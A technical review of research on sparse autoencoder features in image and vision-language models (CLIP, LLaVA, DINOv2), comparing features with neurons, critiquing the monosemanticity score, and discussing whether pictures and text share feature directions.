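In image models, the pictures that activate a sparse autoencoder feature have more in common than the pictures that activate a neuron, but the difference is modest in tests that use real neurons and human judges. Some studies report much larger differences because they compare features with coordinates rather than neurons, and use a score that favours units that are seldom active.

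### The monosemanticity score

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues score a unit by how alike its pictures are. A separate image model, DINOv2, turns each picture into a vector, and *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of pictures *n* and *m*. The team rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If *a*ₙ is the rescaled activation on picture *n*, the score is

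MS = Σ *a*ₙ *a*ₘ *s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ *a*ₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different pictures. Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to a photograph of a ruler. If the parrots activate a unit at 1 and the ruler activates it at 0.5, the score is 0.8 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4. If the ruler doesn't activate it at all, the score is 0.8.

An earlier version of the paper divided by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. That formula would give the same score, 0.27, to a parrot unit and a unit for parrots and rulers. It would also give every sparse feature a score near zero, because most pairs would have no weight. Both versions report the same scores for CLIP, some as high as 1.00, so the final formula must have produced them.

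To check the score against human judgement, the team showed people the 16 pictures that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each decided by a majority of three answers. People agreed with the score 82.8% of the time overall, ranging from 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The earlier version gave 79.0%, rising from 55.7% to 93.5%. The overall figure gives equal weight to small and large differences, but two features picked at random usually have fairly similar scores, and in those cases the score predicts people's choices much less reliably.

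### Best and average scores in CLIP

The team trained sparse autoencoders at five points in CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. Without an autoencoder, the best unit at each point scored 0.01. When the autoencoders had as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, the best feature at each point scored between 0.57 and 0.86. With 64 times as many features, the best one scored 1.00 at all five points.

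The average feature scored much lower. These are the results for CLIP's final output, which has 768 dimensions:

| Expansion factor | BatchTopK, best | BatchTopK, average | Matryoshka, best | Matryoshka, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

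The best score would tend to rise with width even if features were no clearer, because the best of 49,152 features is likely to score higher than the best of 768. A score of 1.00 may not mean much either, because the score of a feature active on only two pictures is the similarity of that pair, and two near-identical photographs are enough. The average peaks at an expansion factor of 4 and then falls. Halfway through the network, the averages are lower still, at 0.03 to 0.06. Even so, about 90% of the features in the narrowest Matryoshka dictionary for the final output scored higher than the original units.

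### Why the original units all score 0.01

The original units have almost identical scores, with an average of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. About a thousand units are unlikely to all be equally mixed, so the score probably can't measure units of this kind.

These units take both positive and negative values and are rarely exactly zero. Rescaling sets their lowest value to 0, which puts ordinary values in the middle of the range. Nearly every picture then has a substantial weight, so the score is close to the similarity of two random pictures, whatever the unit responds to most.

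For example, ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, 50 of them koalas. Suppose a unit activates at 1 on every koala picture and at 0.5 on everything else. Pairs of koala pictures then receive only 0.0004% of the total weight. If each pair of koala pictures has a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have 0.01, the unit scores 0.01. If it activates at 0 on the other pictures instead, it scores 0.9. In both cases, the 50 most activating pictures are the koalas.

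The results with a different model for measuring similarity fit this explanation. When the team replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the original units scored 0.48 on average, and the features for the final output averaged 0.54 to 0.62. The original units were no clearer than before, so CLIP presumably gives random photographs a higher similarity than DINOv2 does.

The score also depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder may use at once. In one set of dictionaries, the average score was 0.37 with one active feature per picture and 0.07 with 50. Some of the difference may be a real gain in clarity, but the dictionary with one active feature explained only 31% of the variance, while the one with 50 explained 75%. A fairer baseline would make the original units sparse too, by keeping only the strongest few on each picture and treating positive and negative values separately.

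The user study partly avoids this problem, because people saw only the pictures that activated each unit most and some of the units came from CLIP itself. However, the published agreement rates don't separate those units from the features.

The score also underrates features for broad concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka dictionary on photographs of living things and found that the average score rose from 0.06 in the first and most general group of features to 0.24 in the last. A feature for birds can represent a single concept even though a penguin looks little like a hummingbird. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photographs, drawings and writing, might score badly for the same reason.

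### Coordinates are not neurons

The original units are also a weak baseline because none of them are neurons. At four of the five points they are residual-stream coordinates, and at the fifth they are entries in the output vector of CLIP's final projection. The architecture doesn't tie either kind of unit to concepts.

*Network Dissection* (2017) measured how well units in image classifiers matched concepts that people had labelled. In a 256-unit convolutional layer of AlexNet, rotating the axes at random made the units less interpretable, and larger rotations reduced interpretability more. If the original axes had been arbitrary, rotation would have changed which concepts the units matched but not how well they matched them overall. Neurons can therefore be clearer than random directions in the same space, and a poor result for CLIP's coordinates doesn't imply a poor result for its MLP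 neurons.

The narrowest dictionaries, with no more features than dimensions, reached an average score of 0.16 for the final output, compared with a maximum of 0.23 across all widths. Whatever the score measures, most of the gain doesn't require extra features. One possible reason is that some concepts lie along nearly perpendicular directions that don't line up with the coordinates. But the narrowest Matryoshka dictionary explained only 67% of the variance in the final output, so CLIP may well represent more concepts than that dictionary found.

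### Real neurons tested on people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared dictionary units with neurons in two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They measured each neuron after its ReLU and paired each of 80 neurons per model with a dictionary unit from the same layer.

The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, not from a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates a table of activations *A*, with one row per picture and one column per neuron, as

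*A* ≈ *Z Dᵀ*, with no negative entries in *Z* or *D*

Each column of *D* is a direction, and *Z* contains the strength of each direction in each picture. The restriction suits ReLU layers, whose activations are never negative. A sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which a ReLU layer could never output on their own. For each neuron, the team took the 300 pictures that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on them, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

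Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it. They then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

People can sometimes choose the right picture in this task without understanding the unit. For example, if all the weakly activating pictures show monkeys and so does one of the two new pictures, they can pick the other. In two of its three experiments, the team therefore took the contrasting pictures from the same ImageNet categories as the activating ones, or from related categories.

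| Model | Categories matched | Neurons | Dictionary units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the matched experiment on ResNet50, dictionary units cut the error rate from about 24% to 15%. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the gap between 0.01 and 0.82 in CLIP. Dictionary units were easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend with depth.

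The team estimated how much each unit affected the classifier's output, because a recognisable direction is of little interest if it has no effect. The two kinds of unit had about the same effect in ResNet50, and dictionary units had a slightly larger effect in VGG16.

Colin and colleagues considered their control for categories only partly successful, and a later experiment by the same group suggests that the shortcut is substantial. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), they repeated the unmatched task but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the neuron. People should have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The 78.8% for ResNet50's neurons is therefore 29 points above chance but only about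 19 above a realistic baseline. There is no such baseline for dictionary units, so the true gap between them and neurons could be larger or smaller than it looks.

High accuracy on the task means that people can recognise what activates a unit, but not that the unit responds to only one thing. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the nine examples will probably include both, and a participant can match a new picture of a car to the cars. The examples came from the 150 most activating pictures out of 50,000, so the results also provide little evidence about weaker activations, where both neurons and features tend to be less clear.

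The team's method of choosing dictionary units probably also favoured those units. Each one is the most common pattern among the pictures that most strongly activate a single neuron. This is a sensible way to test whether a neuron mixes patterns that a dictionary can separate, but a dictionary for the whole layer would also contain rarer and more obscure units. Colin and colleagues leave the comparison with a whole-layer dictionary to future work. The size of the gap may also depend on the architecture, since Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 had almost no last-layer neurons that were hard to interpret.

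Which model looks clearer can depend on whether neurons or dictionary units are compared. People did about equally well on the neurons of ResNet50 and VGG16, but better on ResNet50's dictionary units than on VGG16's. ResNet50's directions were also spread over more neurons, which the team reads as a sign of greater superposition. In the journal version's abstract, the team calls the representations only "potentially more superposed". This more careful wording is better because concepts can be spread over several neurons without outnumbering them.

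### Models trained without text

CLIP learned from captions, which might explain why its features match things that people can name. One way to test this is to look at models trained only on images, such as DINOv2, which learned without captions or class labels. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same kind of autoencoder to image patches in CLIP and DINOv2, and used the features to find similar patches in other images. Pach and colleagues included another image-only model, WebSSL. Its best feature scored 0.79 at an expansion factor of 1, close to CLIP's 0.82, although the problems with the score affect both figures.

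*Capability ≠ Interpretability* makes a better comparison, because people judged the features. The team trained TopK autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers. In one test, participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected it to be active. A score of 50 is chance. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the team measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The table covers the five larger models:

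| Model | Trained on | Location score | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Pictures with class labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

Training on captions doesn't seem to make features more recognisable. DINOv3 did as well as CLIP, and DINOv2 did about as well as SigLIP, although neither DINO model was trained on captions. The area of the picture that a model's features typically covered was a better predictor. Models whose features covered smaller areas had higher location scores, with a correlation of 0.91, though across only six models. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, which is a good reason to distrust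 labels that researchers assign by looking at a few examples.

These results show that people can interpret features from image-only models. Whether the features are clearer than neurons remains untested here, because the team assumed that neurons were polysemantic and didn't test any in the main experiment.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reported less favorable results for image features. They trained three types of autoencoder on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer. To score a feature, they cut pictures into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. A language model then used the captions to explain the feature and to predict its activation on other squares. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder explained at least 89%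 of the variance. Some of the low scores are probably due to the captions, which may leave out the texture or shape that a feature detects, as the team acknowledges. The team did not compare the features with neurons either.

Their monosemanticity scores were lower still, between 0.0004 and 0.106, and were not clearly related to the caption-based scores. For every combination of model and picture collection, the autoencoder with the most active features scored highest and the one with the fewest lowest, the reverse of what Pach and colleagues found. Dividing by the number of pairs, as in the earlier version of the formula, would produce this pattern because it pushes the scores of sparse features towards zero. If Chiaburu and colleagues used that version, their low scores reflect sparsity more than clarity.

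### Steering LLaVA through its vision encoder

Looking at the images that activate a feature can't show whether a model uses it. Pach and colleagues tested this with LLaVA. They placed an autoencoder after layer 22 of its CLIP image encoder, set one feature to a chosen value on every image token, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the unchanged language model. Unlike Templeton and colleagues, they didn't add the reconstruction error back.

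In one example, the team gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem took on the qualities of a pencil and was eventually only about pencils. When they set a knife feature to negative values for a photograph of knives and strawberries, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the strawberries.

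In a larger test, the team compared each of 100 features with the difference in average activation between pictures with and without the concept. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

| Result | Feature | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Unwanted concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
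| Unrelated content remained | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The results for removing a concept are good evidence that the features are more specific than the difference in averages. Both methods removed the concept equally often, but the features left far more of the unrelated content intact. The results for adding a concept are weaker evidence. The features disrupted the answer less, but they also produced the concept less often, so they could simply have pushed the model less hard. The team didn't report steering with single coordinates or MLP neurons, so features may not have the same advantage over neurons.

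In another check, the team set one of 1,000 features at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to name, in one word, what was in a blank picture. They used CLIP to measure how well the word matched the pictures that normally activate that feature. On a scale where 0% is a random pairing of picture and class name and 100% is a correct one, the match rose from about 28% without steering to 76% with it.

These directions therefore affect the language model roughly as their pictures suggest. This is evidence about the connection between CLIP and the language model, but not about whether CLIP uses each direction as a separate unit. The result also doesn't make the features multimodal, because the autoencoder received only image vectors and LLaVA had already learned to turn those into words.

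Steering was often less precise than the images that activate a feature would suggest. Raising a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA talk about dogs of any kind, and some features with a clear visual meaning had no obvious effect. Pach and colleagues suspect that the language model can't use all the fine distinctions that CLIP makes.

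## Whether images and text share the same directions

Several of Claude 3 Sonnet's features respond to photographs of their concept, although the autoencoder that produced them was trained only on text. But when researchers train autoencoders on CLIP and similar models, which are built to match pictures with captions, most of the features are active for either pictures or text, not both. These findings seem to conflict partly because the models differ and partly because the tests do. A text feature can respond to a picture even when the model represents pictures and words along clearly different directions.

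### The modality gap and the modality split

CLIP's vectors for pictures lie in one narrow cone and its vectors for text in another, even though training pulls each picture towards its own caption. A photograph of a bridge therefore ends up some distance from the caption "a bridge", and a picture is on average closer to other pictures than to text. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

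CLIP's training doesn't necessarily remove the gap between picture and caption vectors, because it only rewards placing a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions. Suppose every picture vector is the sum of a content vector and a fixed "picture" vector, and every caption vector is the sum of a content vector and a fixed "text" vector. If the two fixed vectors are perpendicular to each other and to all the content vectors, they add nothing to the dot product of a picture and a caption, so the right caption still scores highest however large the gap is.

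The modality gap concerns whole vectors. The modality split concerns features: the same concept activates one feature when it appears in a picture and a different one when it appears in text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, documented it in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on 600,000 vectors of captioned photographs and their captions, and gave each feature a modality score:

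score = (average activation on pictures) / (average activation on pictures + average activation on text)

A feature scores 1 if it is active only on images and 0 if it is active only on text. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but they were rarely very active, and single-modality features accounted for almost all of the total activation.

The split holds across training runs. Five dictionaries for SigLIP2, each with 4,096 features, had an average similarity of only 0.16, but their 512 most active features, which supplied about 99% of the activation, had a similarity of 0.92. The most active features also stayed much the same when Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image, so a shortage of either in the training data doesn't explain the split.

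### Single-modality features with shared directions

A feature can be active only on images even if its direction is not specific to images. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how well a vector's position along each feature's direction separated images from text. The directions of many of the most active features separated them almost perfectly. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing, even though the features themselves were active almost exclusively on one modality.

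A sparse autoencoder's cutoff can make a feature active for only one modality even when its direction barely distinguishes images from text. Suppose pictures of a bridge give a bridge feature a reading of 0.30 and sentences about bridges give it 0.27. If the feature needs a reading of at least 0.28 to be among the few that stay active, it will be active for the pictures but not the sentences. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect. Because of it, counts of single-modality features exaggerate how far apart a model keeps images and text.

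The "bridge score" is used to find picture features and text features that correspond. For each pair, it multiplies how strongly one feature is active on pictures when the other is active on the matching captions by the cosine similarity of their directions. A picture feature for surfboards had high scores with a whole cluster of text features for related descriptions. The correspondence is therefore often many-to-many, which matters for any method that looks for one text feature per picture feature. Because the first part of the score is an average product and not a correlation, two features that are active on almost everything can score well even if they are unrelated.

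### Separate dictionaries for pictures and text

If the cutoff were the whole explanation, the model's own directions for a concept in pictures and in text should be the same. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this. They describe a picture vector *x* and its caption vector *y* as

*x* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ and *y* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ *ψ*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the strength of concept *i*, *φ*ᵢ is its direction in pictures and *ψ*ᵢ its direction in text. Earlier methods had assumed that *φ*ᵢ and *ψ*ᵢ are equal. Lee and colleagues let them differ and called any difference cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

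A single autoencoder for both modalities can't cleanly measure the difference between image and text directions, because it may merge them. The researchers therefore trained one autoencoder on images and another on text, with 8,192 features each, for each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They ran both on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and calculated the correlation between each image feature's activations and each text feature's across matching pairs. They then measured the cosine distance between the features' directions, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Identical directions have a distance of 0, and perpendicular ones have a distance of 1.

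Features that were active together tended to point in more similar directions, but not in the same one. Even among pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more, the distances between their directions centred clearly above zero in all four models, and the same was true of larger versions of the models. In CLIP, for example, a picture feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

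Correlation is an imperfect measure of shared meaning, since a feature for baseball bats would also correlate with the word "pitcher". Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in the photographs. For each kind, they picked the picture feature that best distinguished photographs with the object from those without it, and the text feature that best distinguished captions that mentioned the object from those that didn't. The mean distance between the paired features was 0.511.

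Some of this distance may come from comparing features that aren't exact counterparts. The team used labels to choose 65 pairs of features, one from each dictionary. When they matched the two dictionaries by correlation instead, they got only 29 of the same pairs. For the other 36, at least one of the two methods must have missed the best counterpart.

Training noise adds to the distance as well. Two autoencoders trained on the same kind of data also disagree about directions, so the team trained a second one for each modality and compared pairs with a correlation of at least 0.6:

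| Dictionaries compared | Mean cosine distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Two for pictures | 0.168 | 34° |
| Two for text | 0.170 | 34° |
| Pictures and text, all pairs | 0.560 | 64° |
| Pictures and text, most stable 10% of features | 0.34 | 49° |
| Pictures and text, most stable 5% of features | 0.27 | 43° |

The difference between the first two rows and the third is good evidence that images and text use different directions, but how far apart those directions are is less certain. If each autoencoder's errors are independent, noise reduces the measured cosine similarity to about 0.83 times its true value. The measured similarity of 0.44 then corresponds to a true similarity of about 0.53, or a distance of 0.47. The last two rows suggest an even smaller distance for the features that training recovers most reliably.

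How common a concept is, rather than noise, could also explain why the stable features are closer. Common concepts tend to give stable features, and Lee and colleagues suggest that training aligns common concepts more than rare ones because common concepts contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs. The distance between images and text may therefore be small for common concepts such as "dog" and large for rare ones such as "yak".

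They also prove that whenever there is a modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions in pictures and text. If all the directions were the same, each picture vector would equal its caption vector, and there would be no gap. But the proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strength. A caption that doesn't mention the sky in its picture breaks this assumption, so the measurements are much better evidence than the proof.

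### Room for two directions or one

Whether a shared autoencoder splits a concept depends on how many features it has. Suppose the model has *n* concepts, each with a picture direction and a text direction, and the autoencoder has *m* features. Lee and colleagues analyse the limit where concepts are so rare that an input seldom contains more than one, and where the autoencoder keeps only its strongest feature.

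Corollary 1 covers the case *m* ≥ 2*n*. The reconstruction error is then lowest, apart from terms that vanish in this limit, when the decoder's directions are

*W* = [*φ*₁ … *φ*ₙ *ψ*₁ … *ψ*ₙ 0 … 0]

in any order. Each concept gets one feature for pictures and another for text, and the remaining features go unused. Nothing in the loss rewards the autoencoder for putting the two versions of a concept together, so the modality split is what accurate reconstruction should produce.

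Theorem 1 covers the case *m* < 2*n*, in which some directions have to share a feature. Call the 2*n* directions *θ*₁ to *θ*₂ₙ. The best dictionary divides them into *m* groups *A*₁ to *A*ₘ so as to maximise

Σⱼ λₘₐₓ( Σ *M*ᵢ over *i* in *A*ⱼ ), where *M*ᵢ = E[*z*ᵢ² | *z*ᵢ ≠ 0] *θ*ᵢ*θ*ᵢᵀ

Here λₘₐₓ is a matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much of a group's squared length one direction can capture. Each feature points in the direction that captures the most. If all concepts are equally strong when present, the groups tend to contain directions separated by small angles.

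The average distance for the labelled objects shows what merging costs. A distance of 0.511 is a cosine similarity of 0.489, or an angle of about 61 degrees. The best single direction lies halfway between the two, about 30 degrees from each. A feature with this direction has an activation of 0.86 for either version of the concept at full strength, and it captures

(1 + 0.489) / 2 = 0.74

of each version's squared length. It loses the other 26%. Anyone looking at this feature's activations would see a strong response to both pictures and text and call it multimodal, but the model has no such direction. A narrow dictionary can therefore look multimodal for lack of room.

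A small dictionary won't always merge the image and text directions for the same concept, because the theorem groups directions by angle, not by meaning. If the directions for photographs of bridges and photographs of viaducts have a cosine similarity of 0.7, merging them loses only 15% of each. A small dictionary would merge those two before it merged photographs of bridges with the word "bridge". It can therefore produce features that are too broad within one modality as easily as features that span both.

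Real autoencoders also merge directions when they have more features than directions to represent. Lee and colleagues trained a shared autoencoder with 8,192 features on artificial vectors generated from 3,072 directions. The autoencoder still tended to merge the picture and text versions of a concept when they were close but not identical. Many features may have died in training, which would leave fewer usable features than the full 8,192. The number of live features is therefore a better measure of capacity than the width, as it is for text dictionaries.

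### Evidence that some features cover both

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, attribute part of the split between images and text to the autoencoder. They call a dictionary modality-split if no feature is ever active for both a picture and a text. They prove that if such a dictionary can represent a set of matching pairs, another dictionary can represent the same pairs so that the picture and text in each pair share at least one active feature, using at most one more active feature per input. The theorem allows the new dictionary one extra feature for every pair in the data, which is a million extra features for a million captioned pictures, so it does not prove that a compact shared dictionary exists.

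Kaushik and colleagues encourage shared features by adding a penalty on matching pairs to the loss. If a feature has activation *a* on the picture and *b* on the caption, it adds √(*a*² + *b*²). Two separate features with an activation of 1 each therefore add 2, while one feature with an activation of 1 on both adds only 1.41. With this penalty and some random masking in training, they found more features that covered both modalities in CLIP and in a similar model for sound and text.

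*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for shared features. The researchers assume that a concept shared by pictures and text should have the same energy (average squared activation) in both. They built this "Iso-Energy" assumption into an autoencoder as a small reward for giving matching pairs similar activations, and trained it on a million vectors from each of six CLIP-style models. Most of the resulting features were moderately active for both pictures and text. A few very strong features were active for only one of the two and acted as constant offsets for it.

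Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the split between shared and single-modality features by removing the single-modality ones. Picture vectors and text vectors then overlapped almost completely, which closed the modality gap. The models could still match pictures with captions, and recall hardly changed in five of the six. In the sixth, the smaller CLIP, recall fell by 0.125, so the removed features contributed to matching in that model. The researchers also tried changing a picture's vector with words. They added the difference between "blue" and "red" to the vector for a photograph of a ruby, aiming to get a sapphire. The ordinary sum was far from the vector of any real picture. Using only the shared features gave a vector much closer to those of real pictures, and searching with it found the sapphire.

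Their conclusion that shared features carry the entire match between pictures and text is too strong for their own figures. One of their measures is the ratio of the alignment that shared features explain to the alignment that single-modality features explain:

| Model | Ordinary autoencoder | With the Iso-Energy reward |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 |
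| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

In SigLIP2, where the ratio is 1.48, single-modality features still account for about 40% of the alignment. The ratio rises more than tenfold only in the smaller CLIP and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other models, although the paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models.

The reward could itself create the shared features. Lee and colleagues prove for a single concept that such a reward has no effect below a certain strength, and that above it the two directions merge and reconstruction gets worse. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for this problem with artificial data. When the two versions of each concept had different directions, their autoencoder recovered the true concepts as well as an ordinary one did, with a matching accuracy of about 82%. When the directions were identical,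 the ordinary autoencoder reached only 29% and theirs 52%. So an ordinary autoencoder can miss shared directions, and finding separate image and text features doesn't prove that the model uses two directions. But Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary shared autoencoder did well when the directions were identical. The two teams used different kinds of autoencoder and different artificial data, so neither result settles what happens in CLIP.

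Lee and colleagues also compared the methods directly on CLIP, with the same total number of parameters. In their own method, they train separate dictionaries and then pair the features by correlation, which leaves the directions unchanged.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy | Labelled objects with matching features, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
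| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% | 16 |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 18 |
| Shared, with group penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% | 5 |
| Separate, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 29 |

Separate dictionaries did best on captions and labelled objects, which supports the view that pictures and text have their own directions. However, the group penalty did slightly better at classifying ImageNet photographs, despite having the least accurate reconstruction. In a further comparison, linking the two dictionaries with a rotation that could mix features worked better than pairing features one to one. The rotation ranked a correct caption first 25.5% of the time, against 18.7% for one-to-one pairing. This fits the surfboard example, in which one picture feature corresponds to several text features.

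A fixed offset can reconcile some of these results. If each picture direction were a shared direction plus the same "picture" vector, and each text direction were that shared direction plus the same "text" vector, a dictionary could use one feature per concept and two for the offsets. It could also use two features per concept and none for the offsets, which needs fewer active features but a wider dictionary. Similarly, an autoencoder could use separate "bridge" and "French" features or a single "bridge in French" feature. But a fixed offset can't explain all the results, because the separate autoencoders of Lee and colleagues had bias terms that could absorb an offset common to all pictures or all text, and the directions still differed.

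A simpler approach is to measure CLIP's own coordinates without an autoencoder. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) scored each coordinate of CLIP's output using more than 10,000 pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they divided the size of the coordinate's value on the picture by the combined size of its values on the picture and the caption. The coordinate's score was the average of this share over all the pairs. They labelled a coordinate cross-modal if its score was within one standard deviation of the mean, and otherwise assigned it to pictures or text. They describe most coordinates as cross-modal and found that these capture things that both pictures and words can express.

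This is weak evidence for sharing. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, however strongly the modalities differ. The score also ignores signs, so a coordinate with a value of 0.3 on every picture and −0.3 on every caption counts as perfectly balanced. The paper's deletion test counts only 44 of 1,024 coordinates as cross-modal, a number that the stated rule could hardly produce. Deleting the picture coordinates lowered accuracy on pictures from 77.6% to 75.0%, but deleting the same number at random lowered it to 75.7%, so the labels made little practical difference.

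### Where pictures and text meet in generative models

Picture tokens and text tokens pass through the same layers in LLaVA and similar models, so researchers can ask at which layer the two start to share features. To study this, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b with a single linear map and trained only the map. They left the language model unchanged, so existing dictionaries trained on its text activations still fitted it exactly.

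They applied these dictionaries to the picture tokens at every layer and measured the reconstruction error, the number of active features, and how often the features' descriptions fitted the picture. For the last measure, they removed features that were active on too many inputs, took the three strongest remaining features, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the text features represented picture tokens poorly, even though the map feeds pictures into the model at the same point as words.

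This experiment resembles the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, but includes a measurement at every layer. The design favours sharing, since a frozen language model cannot develop new directions for pictures. Even so, sharing appeared only two-thirds of the way through the network.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model was trained on pictures. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features on a balanced mix of picture and text tokens at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For a sample of features, people separately described the pictures and the text that activated each one, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. Pictures and text mostly activated different features, but the share of multimodal features was higher in deeper layers.

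The raters also judged neurons in the same way, which few studies of multimodal features have done. Features were only slightly easier to interpret than neurons, and the share of multimodal neurons also rose with depth. More of the neurons responded only to text. If these are true MLP neurons and not coordinates, the dictionary can't have produced the rise with depth, because neurons don't depend on one. The result also weakens the idea that only features reveal sharing between images and text. However, the sample was small, with about 250 units across five layers.

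Features did better than neurons in a different comparison. Rajaram and colleagues computed a vector, the average difference between pictures of two kinds of object. Adding it to the picture tokens could make the model describe one kind as the other. About 20 features approximated this vector well enough to reproduce most of its effect, while neurons gave a worse approximation.

They then tried the same with words, adding the difference between the model's vectors for two class names to the picture tokens. This worked no better than adding a random vector, although differences calculated from pictures worked well. If pictures and words shared directions at the layers where the model reads the picture, the vectors from words should have had some effect.

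Rajaram and colleagues explain the failure by timing. Setting all the picture tokens to zero ruined the model's descriptions when done in early layers but hardly affected them after layer 12, which suggests that the text tokens already contain the necessary picture information by then. The picture tokens come to resemble text mainly in later layers, when the model has largely stopped using them, so a multimodal feature found on late picture tokens may be real but have little effect on the answer. The evidence on timing isn't conclusive, because the team scored whether descriptions were coherent, and a coherent description can still be wrong. But adding picture vectors also had less effect in later layers, which supports the same explanation.

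Other studies also found that the mismatch is greatest in the early layers. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapted a language model's dictionaries to its multimodal version. It found that training on picture tokens rotated features furthest from their original directions in the early layers, and attributes this to the projection that feeds pictures into the language model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the top 1% of features in LLaVA 1.5 for pictures of an ImageNet class with those for text about it. It found some overlap for most of the classes examined, but presents this as a preliminary, qualitative result.

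A feature that is active for both pictures and text may not mean the same thing in both. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one dictionary on picture and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, the text that activated a given feature had a similarity score of 0.87, but the picture regions that activated it scored only 0.49. One feature for a park bench was also active on the grass. When Liao and colleagues added a penalty that made features follow the outlines of objects, the share of features with matching explanations for pictures and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5. They applied the penalty only to pictures, so some of the mismatch must have come from the autoencoder, not the model.

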